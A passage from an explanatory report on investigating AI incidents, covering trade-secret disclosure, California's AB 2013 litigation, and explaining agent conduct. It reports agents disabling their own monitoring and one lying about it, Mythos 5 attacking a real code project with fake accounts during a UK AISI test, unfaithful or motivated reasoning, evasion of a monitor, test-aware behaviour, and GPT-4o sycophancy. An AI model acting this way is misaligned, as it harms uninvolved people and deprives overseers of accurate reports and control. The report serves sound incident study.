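| Harm | If the company publishes | If only a court, regulator or bound expert sees the information |
|---|---|---|
| **Copying** | Every competitor can use it, permanently | Competitors learn nothing unless someone leaks it or later uses it in another job |
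| **Gaming** | Applicants can change whatever is easy to change | Applicants learn nothing unless someone leaks it |
| **Attacks** | Attackers can study the defences | Hackers have one more place to steal it from |
| **Personal data** | Anyone can read about the people in the files | The investigator still reads about them |

Personal data is the exception because a borrower loses some privacy as soon as a stranger opens her file, even if the stranger tells nobody. Investigators can reduce this harm by removing names or asking for a sample, but they can't avoid it entirely if they need to check individual files.

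The other harms occur only if confidentiality fails. That risk is small for a list of thresholds and more serious for the weights of a leading model, since one stolen copy would give a competitor or an attacker nearly everything. It makes sense to have the investigator examine the weights on the developer's premises, as Ezell and colleagues suggest, rather than send a copy to an agency.

### California's training-data law

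Arguments about publication now have a test case in California. Assembly Bill 2013, or AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers who offer generative AI to the public in California, whether free or for payment, and covers systems released since January 2022. They must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The law itself, section 3111 of the California Civil Code, lists twelve topics, which cover:

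- who supplied or owns the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how many data points they contain, in ranges if necessary, and of what types
- whether they include personal information, aggregate consumer information, or material under copyright, trademark or patent
- how they serve the system's purpose, and whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them
- when the developer collected the data and first used them
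- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated

The law exempts systems used only to protect security or fly aircraft, and systems built for national defence and supplied only to federal bodies. It contains no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general law on unfair competition.

Developers have responded cautiously. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in five short paragraphs. It mentions public data, synthetic data, and data from partners, users and human trainers, amounting to "trillions of tokens" (a token is a small unit of data, such as part of a word). Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's alert, found that Anthropic had explained more, including its use of a general-purpose crawler to collect public web pages, but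 that neither company had named a specific dataset. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) similarly refers to "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets".

Such summaries would hardly help anyone investigate an incident. If an assistant keeps giving dangerous medical advice, an investigator gains little from learning that its maker used public data. The EU requires a separate public summary. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) at least covers a single model and its later releases, so a reader knows which system it describes.

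### xAI's challenge

xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025 and published a limited summary of its own the next day. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow. As an example of the vagueness, PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports xAI's complaint that developers can't tell whether they may simply give "the Internet" as a source or must name particular sites.

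The argument about compensation relies on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case in which the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given a federal agency health and safety data about its pesticides. The Court held that disclosing the data could amount to a taking if the law guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto submitted it, but not if the law had given notice that the agency might disclose it. AB 2013 covers models released before it was enacted. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that this could help xAI, but that xAI will struggle to show that the law requires it to reveal any secret if California accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's.

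On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but said xAI had not alleged that its own were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

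xAI did better on free speech. The judge thought that the summaries were probably commercial speech, which states may regulate more freely, but he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point. He was less sympathetic about vagueness, since xAI had complained that the law did not define "dataset" but had used the word throughout its own complaint.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remained in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so even a decision for California would leave the constitutional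 questions open.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit supporting California, compares the summaries to an ingredient label and points out that the law doesn't require anyone to produce datasets, algorithms or source code. The comparison fits the law, but the summaries developers have published are less specific than an ingredient label. OpenAI's, for example, lists only broad categories.

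The judgment so far suggests that a secrecy claim has to concern particular information. Training data could still be secret, and a developer with unusual sources and better evidence might do better than xAI. SB 53, California's law on the most capable models, takes a gentler approach by letting developers remove trade secrets from what they publish.

### The critics

Some critics accept that companies need trade secrets but object to how they use them. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the law professor Rebecca Wexler examined criminal cases. In one, a Pennsylvania court refused to let a man facing the death penalty see the source code of a forensic program that had generated the critical evidence against him. The vendor had said the code was a trade secret.

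Wexler argues that courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege in criminal cases. A privilege is a right to withhold relevant evidence, such as what a client tells a lawyer in confidence. She considers this one unnecessary because a judge can already reject requests for irrelevant material and order the defence to keep the rest confidential. A defendant wants to test the evidence against him and is very unlikely to start a rival software company. Wexler also warns that a privilege would encourage companies to claim secrecy for more than they need to.

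Her argument is strongest when the state is trying to imprison someone. A person refused a loan has less at stake, and if a rival lender sues the bank, it may well want the formula in order to copy it. But her point about confidential disclosure doesn't depend on the type of case.

Charles Graves and Sonia Katyal, in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* (2021), think that trade secrecy claims now extend beyond their original purpose of preventing unfair competition. In a passage that Cofone and Strandburg quote, Graves and Katyal observe that companies have learned to delay disclosure by calling "sensitive or embarrassing information" a trade secret. They want courts to use simple tests that protect secrets when disclosure would cause real competitive harm, and allow disclosure when the public interest is strong and the competitive harm is doubtful.

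The bank's error rates show why the usual legal test may not be enough. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses 15% of creditworthy newcomers. Customers might leave if they knew, so the figure literally has commercial value because it is secret. But no competitor could use it to build a better model. A court might protect the figure if it asked only whether secrecy was worth money to the bank, but probably not if it asked what a competitor could do with it.

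Courts can also limit disclosure to what a particular claim requires. John Villasenor's *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* (Brookings Institution, 2019) proposes applying the ordinary law on defective products to harm from AI. Under that law, an injured person has to prove a defect but doesn't have to explain everything the product does. A cyclist who says that a car's software waits too long before braking needs the braking threshold, the tests behind it and any alternatives the company considered. The company could keep its source code and most of its training records secret.

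A narrow request works only if she already suspects the threshold. If the problem was instead that the training images contained few cyclists at night, the request would miss it. Investigators often have to review the records broadly before they can say which ones matter, and companies have the most reason to object to a broad review.

Tschider would put less emphasis on the algorithm because, she argues, its safety and fairness depend largely on the data, training and surrounding system. She proposes a registration scheme, partly modelled on patents, through which companies would share details of these for outside review. Companies would not have to explain an algorithm that they may not understand themselves. But the scheme would not settle the dispute over secrecy, because xAI also regards its data sources and cleaning methods as secrets.

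### Does disclosure reduce innovation?

The strongest argument for secrecy is that developers will invest less if they have to disclose more. The evidence for this prediction is thin for AI. xAI's motion supports it mainly with two witness declarations about what competitors would do, and the judge found the company's account too general. OpenAI's continued model releases since publishing its summary are only weak evidence against the prediction, because the summary gave competitors almost nothing to copy.

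Research on other kinds of disclosure is mixed. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, by Matthias Breuer, Christian Leuz and Steven Vanhaverbeke, studied European rules that force companies to publish their financial statements, and found that they discouraged innovation. Other companies learned from the published accounts, but apparently not enough to make up for the loss. By contrast, *Patent Publication and Innovation*, by Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu, found that when the United States began publishing most patent applications earlier, other inventors built on them sooner and seemed to duplicate less work.

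Neither result applies easily to training data. Financial statements reveal little about how a product works, and a patent applicant may still gain an exclusive right after publication. Both studies also concern public disclosure, so they provide little support for withholding records from an investigator who must keep them confidential.

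## Can the conduct of language-model agents be explained afterwards?

Even an investigator who receives everything the developer holds may be unable to explain a language-model agent's conduct, because developers already have that access and cannot always explain what their own agents did. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company thought this behavior could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

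Developers can look for an explanation in the reasoning the model wrote while it worked, in its internal calculations, or in what happens when they rerun the events with something changed. An incident from July 2026 is unusually well documented because the organization that ran the agent and the company that built the model both investigated it and published their findings.

### An attack during a safety test

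The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well AI agents could hack by having them retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' usual safeguards against hacking. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI ran seven models 122 times in all, and agents took 19 prohibited actions on the real internet across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

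In the most serious run, after permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 concluded that a machine in the test downloaded software from a public code-sharing site. It submitted malicious code to a project on that site and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The project's developers were real people with no connection to the test. Nobody accepted the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

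Some causes are easy to establish. In the UK AISI test of Claude Mythos 5, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route, so the agent could hardly succeed by permitted means. It could contact the maintainer only because it had internet access. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI's admission that its own design choices "to some degree" enabled the behaviour.

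These conditions made the attack possible, but they don't explain why the agent chose it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test in ways that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

### The agent's written reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. The reason written there can differ from the one that produced the answer, although the text looks like better evidence than a later account because it dates from the time of the decision.

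Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a hint pointing to one of the answers. If the model switched to that answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. They used six kinds of hint, including a claim that a Stanford professor favoured the answer and a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to it. They corrected their figures for switches that happen by chance.

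Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. For the hint about unauthorised access, the figures were 41% and 19%. The reasoning that omitted the hints was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned them, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for following a hint to a wrong answer. It learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in five of the settings it mentioned the hint in its reasoning in fewer than 2% of cases. An investigator who read only the reasoning would usually have found an argument for the wrong answer and no sign that the model had followed a hint.

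The results depend heavily on the test. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave models no hints. They asked whether one thing was larger than another, then asked the reverse, and looked for pairs where a model consistently gave contradictory answers with a plausible argument for each. This happened in 13% of question pairs for the small model GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned in writing first.

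METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment later in 2025 with hints that were harder to use. When a model could exploit a hint only by working through several steps, its written reasoning almost always contained those steps. A long attack by an agent also takes a lot of planning, so investigators can probably learn from the written reasoning what the agent was trying to do. The reasoning may be a poorer guide to why the agent treated the action as acceptable, since that judgement takes no calculation.

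The July incident fits this pattern. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 laid out its plan in detail and called the people it was targeting "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the test. AISI's full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), gives reasons to doubt that the model had simply made a mistake, although an investigator could conclude that from the reasoning.

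When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers keep such files. Another was that the clocks in the test showed 2026, which was the correct year. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured the same conclusion. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

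Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's conclusions seem to depend on what would let it finish the task. The one-sidedness is good evidence for that, though perhaps weaker than it appears. The maintainer was in fact real, so the researchers may have accepted a weak argument for that conclusion more readily than a weak argument against it.

They also ran simulations of the incident with several models and read the full reasoning in every run where an attack continued. Possible harm to real people or systems came up in the reasoning in 11% to 57% of those runs, depending on the model. In the rest, an investigator can't tell whether the possibility of harm played no part or the model did not write it down.

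Misleading reasoning can also prevent anyone from noticing an incident. After a similar incident in one of its own tests, Anthropic found that its monitoring program would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the reasoning made the actions look legitimate. Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the July incident at all without the written reasoning. An investigator should treat such reasoning much like testimony from a witness who may be unreliable, and should ask for the complete text, since some companies supply only a summary.

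### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also measure what happens inside a model as it responds to a particular prompt. Feature attribution covers only the inputs and the output, whereas an attribution graph tries to trace the steps in between. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) set out the method in *Circuit Tracing*:

1. **Train a more readable substitute.** A model's own neurons, the small units that do much of its calculation, are often hard to interpret. The researchers train a larger set of units, called features, to reproduce the neurons' combined output while keeping only a few features active at a time. Many features then respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. (These are not the "features" of feature attribution, which are inputs.)
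2. **Fit the substitute to one prompt.** They run the prompt through the original model and copy its attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on earlier ones. Wherever the features give the wrong result, they add a correction.
3. **Calculate the connections.** One feature's contribution to another is its activity multiplied by the strength of the connection. If the Texas feature has an activity of 4 and its connection to a feature for "Austin" has a strength of 0.5, it contributes 2.
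4. **Remove what hardly matters.** They keep the features and connections that contribute most to the output.
5. **Label the rest.** They read passages that activate each feature, decide what it represents and group similar ones.
6. **Check the result.** They suppress or replace features in the original model and see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible diagram because changing the supposed cause changed the answer.

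The graphs can also expose false explanations. When Claude added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. In another case, the researchers gave Claude a calculation it could not do, along with a user's suggested answer. Its written working looked normal, but the graph showed that it had started from the suggested answer and invented an intermediate result to fit.

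An investigator would find this very useful, but the method often fails. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are among the successes. The graphs leave out several things:

- They take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model drew on one part of a text rather than another. In an incident like EchoLeak, where the model acted on instructions hidden in an email, this could be the main question.
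- The corrections stand for calculations that the features failed to capture. Nobody can label them.
- They include only active features, and an investigator may need to know why something stayed inactive, such as a feature for harm to real people.

The length of agents' runs is a further problem. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words, and agents process far more text than that. In simulated hacking tests that Järviniemi and colleagues ran later, one model reached its limit of a million tokens in 153 of 200 runs. An investigator would have to choose a few moments to examine, probably from the written reasoning, and could miss the one that mattered.

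Work from late 2026 may make part of this easier. Researchers had trained substitute features because they thought a typical neuron mixed unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), estimating that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. The estimate counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, so a neuron can have one job in each direction. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) separately found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

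If this holds for other models, investigators could trace the original neurons and might not need a substitute with corrections. Knowing what each neuron does would help them find which ones contributed to a bad decision, but they would still have to work out how a very large number of neurons combined over a long run.

### Running the incident again

A replay avoids some of these difficulties because the investigator doesn't need to understand the model's calculations. She changes one thing, runs the agent again and observes what it does. This works like a counterfactual explanation of a loan refusal, except that the input is a long history of messages and actions instead of three numbers.

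Järviniemi and colleagues started their replays from the summaries that agents write for themselves. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task it periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, added up to 16 corrections, for instance that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, and let the agent continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI system without internet access generated realistic responses to the agent's actions, so the replays could not affect anyone. The researchers ran 25 replays for each number of corrections they tried, and counted both attacks and preparation for them.

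The researchers separately showed Mythos 5 the same summaries and asked whether continuing would harm a real person. It usually answered correctly once a summary contained about four corrections. But when they let it continue its task, it kept attacking in every replay, even with all 16 corrections. It largely stopped only when they also added a section telling it not to attack.

Anthropic's team replayed the transcript from several points, also without real internet access. The results reported in Bot Mutiny suggest that the timing of a warning matters a great deal.

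| Team | Where the replay began | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Before the attack | Nothing | Attack began in 83% of replays |
| **Anthropic** | Before the attack | The model's earlier reasoning now noted that its actions might harm real people | Attack began in 13% |
| **Anthropic** | Middle or late in the attack | Nothing | Model stopped by itself in 2% |
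| **Anthropic** | Middle or late in the attack | The transcript now showed that it was dealing with real developers | Model stopped in 5% |
| **AISI** | Just before it submitted the code | 16 corrections to the summary | Attack continued in 25 of 25 |
| **AISI** | Just before it submitted the code | 16 corrections and an instruction not to attack | Attack continued in 3 of 25 |

Anthropic suggests that the attack had "momentum". Thinking about harm early on usually prevented it, but the same information had little effect once the attack was under way. AISI's replays fit this well, since they began after Mythos 5 had chosen its target. However, the two teams shared and discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent investigations would be.

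The replays rule out the simplest explanation, that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked the information that the maintainer was real. They also suggest practical measures for developers, such as making agents consider who might be affected before they commit to a plan. But "momentum" mostly describes the results and doesn't identify what in the model keeps an attack going.

One possible cause of the attack is the wording of the original summary. It contained words such as "persona" and "sim", which wrongly described real people and systems as part of a simulation. An agent that writes a mistake into its own summary may later rely on it as fact. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced the misleading words with neutral wording in all their replays. Mythos 5 still attacked, so the words were not necessary for the attack to continue, but the replays cannot show how much they contributed to the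 original attack.

The finding that models act against their own stated judgement also depends partly on how the question is worded. Six of seven models often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

### Why one replay proves little

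A bank's formula gives the same score every time it runs on the same file, but a language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one partly at random. In a long run, an early difference of a few words can lead to a different plan. A replay can therefore only help to estimate how often the agent would behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and cannot recover exactly what happened.

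Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. If this is its true rate, an investigator who runs the same test ten more times has about a 9% chance (0.79¹⁰) of seeing no violation. Ten runs without a violation could therefore mislead her into thinking the problem had gone away.

Rare behaviour is much harder to reproduce. If an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 runs, an investigator needs about 30,000 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it. She can reduce this number by starting the replays close to the harmful decision, as both teams did, but then she takes everything that led up to it as given.

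The effect of a change is also uncertain when there are few replays. With the instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays, or 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 31%. The instruction clearly helped, since the attack had continued in every replay without it, but a developer could only roughly estimate the remaining risk.

### Models that suspect a test

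Replays also rely on the agent behaving as it would in the original situation, which it may not do if it detects the simulation. It may attack more readily than in reality if it treats its targets as fake, or behave unusually well if it recognises a test of whether it respects its limits.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran into both problems when they tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the July incident was a one-off. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. When a model held back, they read its reasoning to see why.

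| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its writing for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5** | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| **Opus 4.8** | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| **Opus 5** | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| **Mythos 5.1** | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
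| **Opus 5.5** | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The incident was evidently not a fluke. Even a rate of zero can be less reassuring than it looks. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but its reasoning mostly listed practical obstacles, so it might have tried if the attack had been easier.

In 89% of its runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack real people. AISI left the model out of its main analysis of the July incident for the same reason.

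Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of its runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic thinks that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI says that it cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. The published replays do not settle this. Researchers would need tests that the models cannot distinguish from real work, and AISI is trying to make its simulations more realistic.

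Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its models treated their surroundings as a simulation even in real tasks, in 0.76% of those inside the company. An agent that causes real harm might therefore write that its surroundings are simulated. Investigators cannot dismiss harmful conduct in a test just because the model said it was in a simulation.

### What the developer could still find out

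AISI's researchers suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks, and so favoured reasoning that reached whatever conclusion let it continue. This would explain why its errors were one-sided and why its actions differed from its answers when asked. The researchers call their evidence indirect because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model.

Anthropic has that information but still presents momentum as a hypothesis. According to Bot Mutiny, it also lists weaknesses in its method: the replays may not have matched the original conditions, a Claude model invented the responses to the agent's actions, and other language models classified the results, which the researchers could not fully check by hand. METR is now reviewing the incident independently, with access to the transcripts.

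To test the suspicion about training, researchers could train otherwise similar models with different rewards and compare how they behave in the same replays. This experiment would require the training records and a great deal of computing power.

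## Do design and training records show the cause of an incident?

Anthropic's training records might explain why Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, but AISI's researchers did not have them. Developers and investigators have used such records to explain other incidents, including a fatal crash, a chatbot that flattered its users and another that praised Hitler.

### A crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division was driving itself when it killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline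 of the last few seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| **5.6** | 44.3 | Radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| **5.2** | 44.6 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detected an unknown object, and the system predicted that it would stay still |
| **4.2 to 2.7** | 44.8 | The classification changed several times between vehicle and unknown object |
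| **2.6 to 2.5** | 44.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle, at first standing still and then travelling along the next lane |
| **1.5** | 43.8 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| **1.2** | 43.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, found that it could no longer steer around her, and began a one-second delay |
| **0.2** | 40.5 | The delay ended, and the system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
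| **0.02** | 39.0 | The operator took the steering wheel |

To understand this behaviour, NTSB also needed to know the rules that Uber's engineers had written. Three of them mattered most:

- **Tracking.** Whenever the system changed an object's classification, it ignored the object's earlier positions. A woman walking steadily across the road therefore kept appearing as a new object with no history.
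- **Pedestrians outside crossings.** The system did not expect people to cross the road away from a marked crossing. It could predict such a path only if it kept recognising the person as a pedestrian, which never happened here.
- **Emergency braking.** If avoiding a crash required very hard braking, the system waited one second in case of a false alarm or in case the operator took over. If it still could not avoid the crash within its braking limits, it slowed gradually and did not brake hard to soften the impact.

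Removing the one-second delay would probably not have prevented the crash. Uber had limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and allowed it to increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. The car therefore needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, but it had only 1.2 seconds left when it detected the emergency. The more serious failure was that it had spent over four seconds predicting the wrong path.

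According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later ran the sensor data recorded in the crash through its corrected software from September 2018. The company reported that this version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is good evidence that the design caused the failure. But the new version contained several changes, so the test doesn't show which of them mattered, and Uber ran the test itself.

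Uber held nearly all the important records, but outsiders could check some of them. The NTSB examined a playback of the sensor data and video from separate cameras. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy and an ordinary Volvo of the same model. The Volvo's own emergency braking either avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the speed of impact. Uber had disabled that braking system during self-driving tests, partly because the Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's.

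Other records suggest that Uber could have anticipated the danger. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block. The operators' training also covered such pedestrians.

Even so, NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Video showed her looking down, towards where she had put her phone, from 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact. NTSB said Uber's poor safety management, the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight contributed to the crash. The records show how the software failed, but investigators had to judge how much that failure mattered compared with the operator's. The agency does not assign legal blame, and American law bars the use of its accident reports as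 evidence in lawsuits for damages.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to changes in post-training, where several reward signals together determine which answers count as better. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

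OpenAI held all the important records here, which were the list of changes, the weight given to each reward signal and the test results. Its written account describes the tests but does not include the data, so outsiders who observed the flattery could not check OpenAI's explanation for it. The automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

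Drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI had given too much weight to conversations that users liked, which fits the company's explanation. OpenAI also wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery, but three employees told the journalists that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a chat channel to discuss that problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. The channel's messages would probably settle the matter, but they are inside the company.

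The thumbs-up signal may not explain all of the flattery. OpenAI returned to its late March version, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. The April changes may therefore have worsened an existing problem.

To measure each change's contribution, OpenAI could repeat the training with different combinations of changes. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight training runs, including one with none of the changes, and ten changes would take 1,024 runs. OpenAI tests many changes separately before combining them, but these tests can miss a problem that arises only when the changes interact. OpenAI did not report any test of the combinations in its account of the incident.

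### Grok's instructions

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". It also told users how to break into the home of Will Stancil, a lawyer. Outsiders could read one relevant record from the start, Grok's instructions. xAI had announced that it would publish them after it blamed Grok's posts about South Africa in May on an unauthorised change to the instructions, VentureBeat reported.

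*Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) used the published change log to reconstruct the incident. On 6 July, xAI added an instruction that Grok should not avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Two days later, Grok produced its worst posts, and xAI removed the instruction that night. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) also pointed to the instruction as a likely influence.

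The timing gave reason to suspect the line, but it was weak evidence that the line caused the incident. The blogger thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, doubted that such a mild instruction could have had this effect alone. Other possibilities under discussion included changes to how heavily Grok weighted posts on X, to the sources it retrieved, or to its training.

xAI then gave a different explanation. As Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reported, the company blamed a faulty update that was active for 16 hours. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), xAI said it had run "multiple ablations", tests in which engineers remove parts of a system to see what changes. It blamed three instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone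 and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said that these instructions had led Grok to repeat extremist views from the conversations it joined.

None of the three was the line that journalists had found. The published log had helped outsiders form a plausible theory, but they could not test it without the same model and surrounding software. xAI had both, and removing an instruction and rerunning the model is a good way to establish its effect. But xAI's statement gave no figures for how often Grok produced extremist posts with and without each line.

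Outsiders could still check xAI's explanation against Grok's public posts. The historian Angus Johnston called the explanation "easily falsified", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Extremist replies in conversations that contained nothing extremist to copy would be evidence that Grok was not only repeating other people, though the instruction about giving offence might still explain some of those replies.

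### Tracing an output to training examples

Engineers can test the effect of an instruction within minutes by deleting it and running the chatbot again. To learn exactly what effect a training example had, they would have to train the model again without it, because the example has already changed the model's weights and cannot be deleted in the same way.

Training-data attribution tries to estimate that effect without retraining. A common method uses influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted from statistics in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The basic formula is

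change in f if example z is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ)

- θ is the model's weights, and n is the number of training examples.
- f is the output under investigation, for instance the probability that the model gives a particular piece of bad advice.
- ∇L(z, θ) is how much the model's error on example z would change if each weight increased slightly.
- ∇f(θ) is how much the output would change if each weight increased slightly.
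- H, the Hessian, describes how the average training error curves as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, is used to estimate how far the weights would move once z no longer pulled on them.

Suppose a bank estimates the default rate for a type of loan from 100 old files, 20 of which record a default. Its model has a single weight, the estimated rate of 0.20. If a clerk recorded one of those defaults by mistake, the bank may want to know how removing that file would change the model.

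If the error is half the squared difference, ∇L is 0.20 − 1 = −0.80. H is 1, and the output is the weight itself, so ∇f is also 1. The formula predicts a change of −0.80 ÷ 100 = −0.008. The true change is 19/99 − 0.20, or about −0.0081, so the estimate is very close. If the clerk made the same mistake in ten files, the estimates add up to −0.080, but the true change is 10/90 − 0.20, or about −0.089. The approximation gets worse as more examples are removed.

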